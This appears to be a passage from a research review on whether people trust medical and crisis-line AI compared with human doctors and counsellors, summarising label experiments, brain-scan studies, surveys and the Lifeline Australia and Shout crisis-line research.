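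Both papers also compared doctors with medical AI as it was, or as people imagined it, before millions of people had discussed symptoms with a large language model, so the qualifier "currently" matters more in 2026 than it did when the paper appeared.

### Trust in people and trust in AI

A different kind of scan measures the brain's structure instead of its activity. Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023) used it in *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* to study whether people who trust others also tend to trust AI. The participants, 90 healthy young men in China, answered eight questions from a personality test about their trust in other people. They also rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" and their trust in eight products, including Siri, a self-driving car and four human-like robots.

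The correlation between the two kinds of trust was close to zero. With a sample of 90, the true correlation is unlikely to be much stronger than 0.2 in either direction. A patient's general trust in people is therefore probably a poor predictor of whether she would accept an AI. This is compatible with the surveys in which people who felt overlooked by doctors, or who mistrusted medical professionals, were more open to AI. Trust in doctors is much narrower than trust in people, and none of the eight products gave medical advice.

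The brain-structure result is weaker. Men who trusted people more had less dense grey matter (the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies) in a pattern of regions that included the thalamus and dorsal striatum, deep in the brain, and part of the right frontal cortex. Trust in AI had no significant link with brain structure. Montag and colleagues suggest that AI may be too new to have affected brain structure, or that attitudes to it change too easily, but they call both explanations speculative.

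The link with trust in humans explained only about 6% of the variation between participants, and it may not be real. The researchers tested four patterns of brain structure, and only one was related to trust. Its p-value was 0.024 by one of their two measures, so a link at least this strong would appear by chance about once in 40 tests. A strict correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

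An earlier study that asked Americans the same trust questions found that people who trusted more had more grey matter, not less, and mostly in different regions. Montag and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in method or culture and ask for replications.

Two members of the team have since studied generative AI. In *Mapping generative AI use in the human brain*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) describe different neural profiles for practical and socio-emotional use. People may likewise trust an AI that summarises a medical leaflet differently from one they confide in.

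### Brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. It locates brain activity poorly but can time it to within milliseconds, so researchers use it to study the wave that follows a particular event. The closest EEG work to medical AI comes from Ding, Guo and colleagues, who examined how age and a robot's human-like appearance affect people's intention to use online medical service robots. They did not examine whether people would rather have a doctor.

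*A funny companion* (2025) did compare the two sources, but it used jokes, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. Both labels produced the same two brain waves. The first, the N400, typically appears about 400 milliseconds after something that doesn't fit what came before, and it was smaller for the AI's jokes. The researchers suggest that people expect less social skill from an AI and are therefore less surprised when it says something odd. The second wave, which they connect with emotional evaluation, was larger for the AI's jokes. Interpreted in the same way as the 2021 scans, this would mean that people reacted with more feeling to the AI, the opposite of apathy. Jokes and diagnoses are very different, but this result is a reason not to assume that people generally respond to machines with apathy.

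Brain waves aren't a reliable measure of trust either. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had participants watch a simulated algorithm identify the middle letter in rows such as HHSHH, and recorded their brain responses to its mistakes. A similar earlier experiment by de Visser and colleagues had found that a brain wave shortly after each mistake was larger when the algorithm was 90% reliable than when it was 60% reliable, and larger in people who trusted the algorithm more.

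In the new experiment, that wave did not vary with reliability, but a later one did. In one version of the task, the later wave was smaller when trust was higher. Stites and colleagues note that no known brain wave is specific to trust in automation, so they have to infer trust from signals that also reflect surprise or attention. Telling people in advance about the algorithm's bias changed neither their brain waves nor their trust ratings. People seemed to form their opinion of the algorithm by watching it work.

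Response times can reveal some of what happens during a decision without a scanner. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate clinical advice from an AI than from a human. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to accept or reject the advice. They found that people required more evidence when the advice came from an AI, which they interpret as caution. In the second of two experiments, participants also agreed less often with the AI on difficult cases.

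## The same medical advice under different labels

Patients reading medical advice react both to the words and to whoever they think wrote them. In the 2019 experiments, participants read a few lines about a provider but no actual advice, so researchers could measure only what people thought of the provider. Language models can now write advice that resembles a doctor's, so researchers can either change the stated author of the same advice or hide the author and compare the advice itself. Readers usually rate the same advice higher when it is attributed to a doctor, but when the author is hidden, they have rated the AI's advice higher.

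### One text, three stated authors

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,280 people read the same medical advice under different labels. Participants read four short online exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Some were told that a human doctor had written the answers, some that an AI had, and some that a doctor had worked with AI. The third label was accurate in every case, because ChatGPT had drafted the answers and a doctor had edited and added to them.

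The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. People who thought a doctor had written the advice found it more reliable than people who thought an AI had (d = 0.28), and more empathetic (d = 0.27). They did not find it easier to understand. Both effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the doctor group found the advice more reliable than about 61% of the people in the AI group did.

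Participants rated the advice about the same whether it was labeled "human + AI" or just AI. They rated it higher when it was labeled as a doctor's than when it was labeled "human + AI", by 0.29 for reliability and 0.26 for empathy.

The second experiment repeated the test with 1,230 people who matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found the same pattern. Participants also said they would be less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, with or without a doctor (d of at least 0.31).

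At the end, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. In the doctor group 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the group with both. Neither difference from the doctor group was statistically significant. People who rate an AI's advice lower may still be curious to try it, although saving a link takes almost no effort and the platform did not exist. With 410 people per group, the researchers could also have missed a drop of up to about 6 percentage points caused by the AI label.

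Reis and colleagues excluded 137 participants, nearly one in ten, from the second experiment because they named the wrong source when asked at the end. The ratings therefore come only from people who had noticed the label. More people would probably overlook it on a busy website.

### Answers with no label

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, instead hid who had written the advice. They took 150 questions that patients asked on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and had GPT-3, a language model that is now several generations old, answer the same questions. Four doctors rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

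In the first of three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance: they were right for 50% of doctors' answers, 53% of accurate AI answers and 50% of inaccurate AI answers. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated answers without being told the source. The table shows the average ratings, with trust and completeness scored from 1 to 5.

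| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trust | Complete and satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 |

The accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on all three measures. The inaccurate AI answers also scored higher than the doctors', but those differences could be due to chance. People said they were about as likely to follow the advice whichever kind of answer they had read.

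The way the doctors wrote may be part of the explanation. They were typing brief replies to strangers on HealthTap, and one reply, about taping an American football player's fingers, contains several spelling mistakes. Participants found the AI's answers easier to understand, although a computer analysis found no significant difference in length or reading difficulty.

An inaccurate answer can also sound reasonable to someone without medical training. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix the air trapped under their skin. The doctor said no, because such trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung and needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A lay reader could easily take GPT-3's reply for the more careful one.

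However, an answer counted as "low accuracy" even if all four doctors said "maybe". Some of these answers were probably vague or incomplete rather than wrong, and a layperson who was satisfied with them was not necessarily in danger. The experiment still shows that people's satisfaction with medical advice is a poor guide to its accuracy. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but their readers have no better way of spotting the mistakes that remain.

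### How the two results fit together

To compare the effect of the label with the effect of the text, we can put both in standard deviations, using the averages and spreads that Shekar and colleagues report and ignoring the fact that each person rated several answers:

| Comparison | Rating | Difference | In favour of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, doctor or AI label (Reis and colleagues) | Reliability | 0.28 | Doctor |
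| Same text, doctor or AI label (Reis and colleagues) | Empathy | 0.27 | Doctor |
| No label, accurate AI answer or doctor's answer (Shekar and colleagues) | Trust | 0.41 | AI |
| No label, inaccurate AI answer or doctor's answer (Shekar and colleagues) | Trust | 0.19 (not significant) | AI |

People who ask ChatGPT a medical question know they are talking to a machine, so both effects apply. If we add the two, an accurate chatbot answer gains 0.41 for its text and loses 0.28 for its label, which leaves it 0.13 ahead of a doctor's brief reply. This sum is rough because the two studies used different questions, scales and participants, but it shows how people can say they trust doctors more and still be pleased with a chatbot's answer.

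In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that medical answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of the real source. The label made little difference to most ratings. But people trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought the answers came from a doctor than when they thought they came from an AI or a doctor assisted by AI.

The doctor label did not significantly raise trust in inaccurate AI answers. With about 33 people per label, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Reis and colleagues found. If the result holds, though, telling people that an answer comes from an AI makes them more cautious about its good advice but not about its bad advice.

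Doctors react to labels too. Six doctors who didn't know the source of the answers rated the AI's and HealthTap's about equally for accuracy, strength and completeness. Three others who knew the source gave the AI's answers lower ratings on all three measures. These doctors had taken part in the earlier evaluation of the AI's answers, so the groups differed in more than whether they knew the source.

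### A nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT

Both studies used early chatbots. A more recent experiment, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), tested whether people would trust an AI more if it specialised in health. In it, 1,502 US adults saw the same advice attributed to a licensed nurse on an online patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The advice was about whether people with high cholesterol should eat eggs, going to the emergency room for chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to have children later.

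For the first two topics, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AI systems was not significant, so describing the AI as a specialist did not help. Participants also rated the human nurse as more competent (d = 0.58) and more benevolent (d = 0.50) than the AI nurse. These gaps are about twice as large as those in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. Perhaps people see differences more easily when they judge the adviser instead of the advice.

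The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Half of the participants read common-sense advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. The other half read advice that was also accurate but more surprising, such as treating acid reflux when a heart attack was unlikely. Common-sense advice scored 3.46 for credibility and surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.48 for chest discomfort and 0.20 for cholesterol, so people were most reluctant to believe surprising advice when a mistake could kill the patient. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI.

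This may help explain why people accept inaccurate answers. If they judge advice partly by whether it sounds right, a chatbot that repeats a common misconception will seem more credible than one that corrects it.

People who were sceptical of medicine, such as those who thought they understood their own health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent than other people did. The correlation was weak (0.18), and there was none for ChatGPT, but the AI nurse result is consistent with surveys in which people who mistrusted doctors were more open to AI.

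### Stigma and explanations

Embarrassed shoppers prefer a chatbot, so patients with a stigmatised disease might too. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025) tested this with 249 students in China. Each read an online consultation with a doctor, an AI or an AI with human involvement, about symptoms of either AIDS or heart disease.

The students found the AIDS consultation no better or worse than the one about heart disease, whoever gave it, although they felt more guilt after reading it. The stigma therefore gave the AI no advantage. A patient with symptoms of AIDS needs a correct diagnosis, which may matter more to her than avoiding embarrassment, whereas someone buying diarrhoea medicine already knows what she needs and only wants to avoid being judged. The students were also healthy people imagining the disease, and someone who actually feared she had it might react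 differently.

The doctor scored 4.85 out of 7 for credibility, the AI 4.55 and the AI with human involvement 4.56. As in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, human involvement didn't improve the AI's rating. This may be because the students apparently still saw the adviser as an AI. When the researchers asked them how far the adviser was an autonomous AI, with lower scores meaning more autonomous, the averages were 2.71 for the AI, 3.20 for the AI with human involvement and 5.52 for the doctor.

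Each student read the consultation twice, first with only a diagnosis and treatment and then with the reasons for them. Credibility rose from 4.20 to 5.12, and perceived empathy from 3.36 to 4.77. Those gains are much larger than the gap in ratings between the AI and the doctor. But the version with reasons always came second and was longer, so the order or the length may explain some of the gains.

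Explanations also helped the doctor more than the AI on ratings of empathy. When the advice came without reasons, the three advisers seemed about equally empathetic. When it came with reasons, the doctor scored 5.08, the AI 4.59 and the AI with human involvement 4.65. People may see an explanation as a sign of care when it comes from a doctor but not when it comes from an AI.

### Does human oversight make AI acceptable?

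In Study 9 of the 2019 experiments, resistance to the AI disappeared when it only supported a doctor. Later studies disagree about this, partly because they compare a doctor supported by AI with different alternatives. A comparison with a doctor alone helps a hospital judge whether adding AI will make patients trust its doctors less, while a comparison with a chatbot alone helps a company judge whether putting a doctor in charge will make patients trust its chatbot more.

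| Study | Doctor with AI, compared with a doctor alone | Doctor with AI, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Worse | No better |
| Experiment with Chinese students | Worse | No better |
| Riedl and colleagues | Worse | Better |
| Bracic and colleagues | Not tested | Better |

Riedl, Hogeterp and Reuter (2024), in *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, asked 1,183 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine consulting a doctor, a doctor using an AI system and a chatbot in each of four fields: cardiology, orthopaedics, dermatology and psychiatry. People trusted the doctor alone most, the doctor using AI second and the chatbot least. Psychiatry differed from the other fields mainly when the doctor used AI. The researchers had expected psychiatry to differ because treatment there depends so heavily on direct and empathetic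 contact.

In the German-language study, the adviser accounted for 44% of the variation in trust, against about 2% in the first experiment by Reis and colleagues. Part of the gap is statistical, because the 44% excludes differences between participants. But participants in the German-language study also saw all three advisers, while those in Reis and colleagues' experiment each saw only one. As with Hsee's dictionaries, people may not know how to judge a supervised AI until they can compare it with an unsupervised one.

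Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, also had people compare options. Their 3,000 US adults imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI would diagnose it from a photograph. Participants chose between pairs of visits that differed in six features, and the researchers calculated how much each feature raised the chance that someone would pick a visit:

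| Feature of the visit | Rise in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | 11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
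| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most, but this depends on the starting point. Their performance figures are relative to an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would want to buy. If a hospital already has an AI as good as a general practitioner, replacing it with one better than a specialist adds 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), while having a clinician present adds 18.4.

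The researchers did not test how the features combine. If the effects add up, a visit with a clinician and an AI at the level of a general practitioner scores 37.5 (19.1 + 18.4), and a visit without a clinician but with an AI better than a specialist scores 32.5. Patients would then slightly prefer the visit with the clinician and the weaker AI.

Every visit in the study used AI, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a doctor without AI. It does show that adding a clinician makes an AI visit more attractive, at least when people can see the alternative. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* found a similar effect. Telling people that a health professional would oversee an AI device raised the odds that they intended to use it by 47%, compared with 59% for high performance and 73% for regulatory approval. For someone with a 50%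 chance of intending to use the device, the chance would rise to about 60%, 61% and 63% respectively.

The human's role may also explain some of the disagreement. Bracic and colleagues put a clinician in the room, and in Riedl and colleagues' study the patient talked to a doctor. In the other two studies, the human appeared only in the label on a written answer. People may value a doctor they can question more than one who has approved a text. A direct test would have to vary both the doctor's role and whether people see the options side by side.

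### When AI makes a doctor less trusted

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, people saw advertisements for family doctors. Mentioning AI in the advertisement lowered the doctors' perceived trustworthiness and people's willingness to make an appointment by 0.26 to 0.41 standard deviations, about as much as the AI label lowered ratings of the written advice. An advertisement has room for only a few facts, so readers may have wondered why the doctor chose to mention AI.

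Trust also depends on whether the doctor or the AI judges first. In the eye consultations that Schaffernak and colleagues described, trust in the decisions and ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness fell only when the AI suggested a diagnosis before the doctor had formed one. Some participants in the first experiment had proposed that the doctor judge first, so that a wrong suggestion would have no influence. But a doctor who always judges first saves less time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying such a system.

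Patients may also learn that the doctor and the AI disagree. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung scan had shown a small nodule. They could have another scan in six months or further tests immediately. When a radiologist working alone judged the cancer risk to be low and advised waiting, 63% chose to wait, and the figure was the same when an AI agreed with the radiologist. When the AI rated the risk higher and recommended immediate tests, 48% followed the radiologist's advice to wait.

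In the opposite case, where the AI advised waiting and the radiologist wanted more tests, 65% followed the radiologist. People rated a radiologist lower as a provider if she advised less testing than the AI, but not if she advised more. Patients seem to side with the more worrying opinion, which is similar to the finding that they trust an AI more when it gives bad news. A radiologist who thinks the AI has raised a false alarm therefore has an incentive to order the tests anyway to protect her reputation.

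### Who is already asking chatbots

Many people have started using medical AI without a doctor involved. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share that had used social media for it. Landrum and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of hundreds of millions of people worldwide asking health and wellness questions each week. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that use grew most among adults aged 45 and older and people who had not used AI for this before.

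These figures measure use, which only partly reflects preference. Most people in KFF's poll wanted quick advice. Some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or getting health care, so their alternative to a chatbot may have been no advice at all. NORC also found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care.

Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all people who use AI chatbots for health find the information helpful. They use it, for instance, to diagnose themselves or to learn more about lab results. But participants in Shekar and colleagues' experiments were also satisfied with answers that doctors considered inaccurate, so high satisfaction doesn't mean the advice is good.

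UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first hospitals to use AI to answer patients' messages, according to Shekar and colleagues. Patients who write to these hospitals have less choice about using AI than people who open ChatGPT. If an AI drafts the reply and it arrives under the doctor's name, the patient reads AI text with a doctor's label. In the third experiment, people trusted accurate AI answers most when they had that label.

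Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important for a doctor or other provider to tell them when using AI in their care. Yet the label experiments suggest that a clinic that discloses its use of AI will lose a little of its patients' trust, even if the advice is the same.

Requiring a clinician for every use of AI would reassure patients but limit where AI can help. The FDA has cleared a technician-operated system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor, and Bracic and colleagues note that it can reach patients who have difficulty seeing an eye specialist. Nicholson Price, a law professor on their team, warned in Wadley's article that health systems shouldn't assume clinicians will always be available or have the time or skill to oversee AI. In a town without an eye specialist,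 the alternative to the AI system may be a long drive or no examination, and none of the experiments offered participants that choice.

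## The Lifeline Australia survey on AI in a crisis line

Resistance to AI might be strongest on crisis lines, because people who contact them mostly need someone to talk to, whereas patients usually consult a doctor for a diagnosis or treatment. Ma, O’Riordan and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, surveyed Australians about AI at Lifeline, a charity that has run a national crisis line since 1963. Although Lifeline planned to keep its human counsellors and the researchers described software that would assist them, about half of the respondents said they would be less likely to use the service.

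Lifeline had practical reasons to consider such software. It received nearly a million calls in the financial year 2019–20 and answered 84.5% of them. In 2021, one in five calls went unanswered. Ma and colleagues suggest that software could estimate callers' distress from their voice or words and show the counsellor how it changes during the call. Without it, counsellors have to take notes and refer back to them while trying to listen.

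### What the researchers asked

The survey had two samples. In October and November 2019, interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers and surveyed 1,300 adults, whose average age was 53. Between December 2019 and June 2020, 553 people who had contacted Lifeline completed an online version. Their average age was 40, and about three quarters were women. The researchers recruited them through Lifeline's website and social media, a link at the end of its text and chat conversations, and other mental health organisations.

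In the key question, respondents first read that at Lifeline "there is always a real person on the other end", and that technology might in future help counsellors provide better services. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would support Lifeline "collecting information about individual users through technology and automation" to tailor its help to each person. The example was AI that would monitor callers and measure their distress. The next question was whether Lifeline's use of "this type of technology and automation" would make them less likely to use Lifeline, more likely, or neither.

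About a third opposed collecting the information, about a fifth supported it, and nearly half did neither. About half would be less likely to use Lifeline, and only a small minority would be more likely. At least one respondent in six (50% − 33%) therefore did not oppose collecting the information but would be less likely to use the service because of it. Perhaps some people were happy for Lifeline to monitor others but not themselves. Others may have had a different technology in mind when they answered the second question.

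### Age and the odds ratios

Ma and colleagues tested eight characteristics, and only age predicted the answers. The other seven were gender, sexual orientation, country of birth, language spoken at home, Indigenous status, living alone, and which of the two samples the person belonged to. Compared with people under 35, those aged 55 and over had 1.66 times the odds of saying they would be less likely to use Lifeline, and those aged 35 to 54 had 1.48 times the odds. For opposing the collection of information, the odds ratios were 1.55 for those aged 55 and over and 1.52 for those aged 35 to 54.

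Odds are the share of people who gave an answer divided by the share who didn't, so an odds ratio of 1.66 does not mean that 66% more people gave it. Suppose 42% of people under 35 would be less likely to use Lifeline, a figure chosen here to fit the overall result of about half. Their odds are 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.72. Multiplying by the odds ratios of 1.48 for the middle group and 1.66 for the oldest gives odds of 1.07 and 1.20, or about 52% and 55% of people in those groups. The 99% confidence interval for the oldest group's odds ratio runs from 1.15 to 2.38, which in this example would be 45% to 63%. The researchers call the effect small.

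Age and the other seven characteristics together explained less than 3% of the variation in the answers. The model for use of the service put 54% of people in the right group, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The model for opposition was right for 58%, but if only a third of people were opposed, guessing that nobody was would be right for about 67%. Summarising the survey as older people rejecting AI and younger people accepting it would therefore be misleading, although younger people are also more open to chatbots in most commercial polls.

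After adjustment for age and other factors, people who had contacted Lifeline answered much like the general public. The public had 1.23 times the odds of saying they would be less likely to use the service, but the interval ran from 0.87 to 1.75, so there could be no true difference or a moderate one. Having contacted the line apparently did not make people much more or less wary of the technology.

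### The reasons people gave

When the researchers asked why, 795 of the 837 people who would be less likely to use Lifeline gave reasons. By far the most common was that they wanted to speak to a real person, which came up 433 times among 595 members of the public and 126 times among 200 Lifeline users.

| Objection | What respondents feared | Does it apply to software that assists a counsellor? |
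|---|---|---|
| No real person | A robot without compassion or understanding | Only if the software replaces the counsellor |
| Privacy | Leaks, surveillance, an alert that brings the police | Yes |
| Untested technology | Software that misjudges tone or mixed messages | Yes |
| Dislike of technology (public only) | Frustration, especially for older callers | Hardly, since callers wouldn't operate it |
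| Delay (public only) | Menus to get through before reaching anyone | Not necessarily |

Many respondents apparently assumed, contrary to the wording of the question, that machines would replace the counsellors. One Lifeline user, aged 22, wrote that they could talk to Siri instead, and asked what the point of the service would be "if it becomes another computer to talk to". Others mentioned banks' automated phone systems. Ma and colleagues suggest that people had been influenced by films and by bad experiences, including with Robodebt, the Australian government's widely disliked automated debt recovery programme.

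People on the phone had to follow a long question by ear, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Lifeline users could reread it on a screen and raised the same objection. Some respondents may have understood the promise that technology would only help staff but not believed it. Customers told Gartner in 2023 that their main worry about AI in customer service was that it would make it harder to reach a person, and someone who has watched a bank replace its staff with a menu has reason to doubt such a promise. A clearer explanation would correct misunderstandings but might do little to reduce distrust.

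The privacy objections were more directly related to what Lifeline had proposed. Some people feared that their information would leak or be used against them. Lifeline users were more concerned about feeling monitored and losing control over what they shared. One woman warned that distress-detection software could trigger an alert that brought police or an ambulance to someone who only wanted a person to listen.

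### AI, monitoring or a misread question?

The survey could be measuring resistance to AI, resistance to monitoring, or a reaction to something Lifeline never proposed. The reasons respondents gave allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If each mention came from a different person, about 70% of those who explained themselves wanted a real person (559 of 795). If all of them misread the question and would not have objected had they understood it, only the other 30% were reacting to the real proposal, or about 15% of all respondents (0.30 × 50%). If nobody misread it, the figure is 50%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the survey can't narrow it down because nobody checked what respondents thought they were judging.

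Some answers contain more than one kind of objection. A 48-year-old Lifeline user wrote that AI can't sense distress as a human can, which is a fair criticism of the proposed software. The same person added that they would feel worse after talking to an AI, but Lifeline had not proposed having people talk to one.

Lifeline proposed AI that would support a counsellor. In some of the experiments on medical AI, people accepted it more readily when it only supported a doctor, so people who understood Lifeline's proposal might have minded it less. But crisis callers may object to monitoring for reasons that patients generally don't have, such as the fear that the software will send the police to their homes.

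Ma and colleagues also see uniqueness neglect in the answers, because people felt that only another human could understand their circumstances. Some comments fit this interpretation, such as one that AI would miss how the same problem affects people differently from day to day. But among the 126 mentions of a real person by Lifeline users, the most common specific reason was that the experience would be impersonal (46), followed by the superiority of human expertise (30). People can find an exchange with a machine impersonal even if they believe it understands their circumstances.

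The paper also cites the 2019 experiments as evidence that people are less likely to use AI care even when it performs better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead complained about one-sided summaries like this.

### How much the survey can show in 2026

Ma and colleagues collected the survey responses more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Respondents were imagining menus and voice assistants, and most people had never encountered a machine that writes fluent, sympathetic replies. Objections to clumsy software should therefore have weakened since, but objections to police involvement or to talking to something that doesn't care could easily have survived.

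The sample of Lifeline users is also less reliable than its size suggests. The online survey received 1,278 responses, but the researchers excluded 725 from people who had answered less than 60% of the questions or had never contacted Lifeline. Of the remaining 553, only 426 answered the questions about technology, a third of the original number. People who gave up partway may have been more distressed than those who finished, or less interested, so it is hard to know which way their absence biases the result.

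Respondents only predicted their own behaviour, and those who answered "less likely" did not rule it out. They also didn't have to consider that asking for a human might mean a long wait or an unanswered call. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used crisis text lines. One kept texting a line despite not finding it very helpful, because in distress they took whatever help came to mind first. A preference that someone states calmly in a survey may have little effect on what that person does in distress.

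Newer surveys cover related groups rather than crisis-line users themselves. For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Half imagined having suicidal thoughts, and half imagined having a general mental health concern. They all rated seeking help from a human professional and from generative AI on nine pairs of adjectives, such as useless and useful. Seeking help from a human professional scored 2.0 points higher on a seven-point scale for suicidal thoughts (d = 1.36) and 1.7 points higher for a general concern (d = 1.20).

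Those effects are very large, four to five times the effect of an AI label on written medical advice in the experiments by Reis and colleagues. Part of the difference probably comes from respondents rating the two options side by side. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year gave AI about the same ratings as other respondents did. Respondents who used AI heavily for their mental health rated it as highly as a professional for a general concern, but preferred the professional for suicidal thoughts.

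Smaller studies had similar results. Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?*, asked 82 Australians who had tried both AI and a professional to compare the two. They strongly preferred AI for ease of access but rated professionals higher for trustworthiness and satisfaction. In *I Don't Trust AI*, an interview study of college-aged counselling clients, participants differed in how open they were to AI in general, but almost all wanted trained people to handle crises.

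In *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) describe their ongoing review of research on AI in crisis lines. They knew of no earlier review devoted to the subject. They had 3,380 records to screen and expect results by winter 2027.

### What volunteers at a British text line think

Lifeline's respondents objected to AI replacing humans, though nobody had proposed this to them. Greaves and Colucci (2025) asked about such a replacement directly in *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*. In May 2024 they interviewed 13 volunteers and staff at Shout, a British text line, about an "artificial volunteer", an AI that would itself reply to people in crisis.

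The interviewees shared the public's main worry but explained it in more detail. They said texters value someone giving up time for them, perhaps at three in the morning. A person who gets a bot while others get a human might take it as confirmation that they aren't worth anyone's time. One volunteer thought some texters who have stopped caring about themselves still don't want to let down the person they are talking to, and he doubted a computer could have that effect.

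They also saw advantages. Ma and colleagues could not record any because they asked for reasons only from people who would be less likely to use the service. Texters often apologise for burdening the volunteer, and a machine might spare them that feeling. Survivors of sexual abuse might find it easier to tell their story to something that can't judge them, much as embarrassed shoppers prefer a chatbot. Some texters also fear that Shout will call the police. One volunteer guessed that three quarters of high-risk texters end the conversation when he starts asking for a surname or location, though he warned against treating this as data.

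Several interviewees admitted that humans make mistakes an AI might avoid. Volunteers sometimes assume they know what a texter wants without asking, or rush to cheer up someone who needs to talk about their pain. Another volunteer thought that a texter at risk who gives up in a four-hour queue would probably be safer talking to an AI than to nobody.

The interviewees wanted Shout to tell texters plainly if they were dealing with an AI, to keep human volunteers available, and to have people check high-risk conversations. But Greaves and Colucci point out that texters who know a human may be reading could lose the sense of privacy that made the AI attractive. British services also have a legal duty to safeguard children and vulnerable adults, which may rule out a fully confidential AI.

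Thirteen people who volunteered to discuss AI can't represent Shout, let alone other crisis lines. They may have been unusually interested in it, or worried about their own role. They were also guessing how texters would feel, so their account is better evidence of what can go wrong in a conversation than of what people in crisis would choose.

A conversation with a human doesn't always feel human. One interviewee said that texters often tell Shout's newer volunteers they sound like robots. In the Oregon interviews, one young adult compared crisis texting to a company website's automated chatbot, and another received breathing exercises after explicitly asking for something else. LaForge and colleagues trace most of the bad experiences to conversations that felt scripted or ignored what the texter had said, which people who insist on a human presumably hope to avoid.

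### How crisis lines use AI, and what they promise

Crisis lines mostly use AI for tasks surrounding the conversation with a counsellor. According to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, automated tools scan incoming messages for words that suggest high risk so that the most urgent cases reach a counsellor quickly. A keyword scan can miss someone who describes their distress in unexpected words. The council also reports that the Trevor Project, which supports LGBTQ young people, and RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence, have worked with companies such as Google and Amazon to bring AI into their hotlines.

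Training carries less risk, because no one in crisis is involved. Shout's volunteers practise on a simulated texter. In Hepburn's *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?*, the co-founder of ReflexAI discusses the simulations his company builds for the same purpose. Some lines are also exploring software that tracks counsellors' behaviour or reminds them of the next step, according to a review that Crawford and colleagues cite. There is less evidence on note-taking. Crawford and colleagues list documentation among the tasks AI might take on, but don't name a line that has automated it.

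In *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations*, Olson, Madeira and Zuromski (2026) used language-processing software to study what people told Crisis Text Line, an American service, about chatbots in more than 12,000 conversations in 2025.

Lifeline now addresses the main fear in the survey. Its *Our promise* states that its crisis support is "100% provided by real people" and gives this as the reason people may have to wait. While they wait for a text or chat conversation, an automated service called "Lifeline bot" asks them for some information. When the counsellor joins, the name and icon change and the counsellor introduces themselves. This is thorough disclosure, and it doesn't rely on people remembering a sentence from a survey question.

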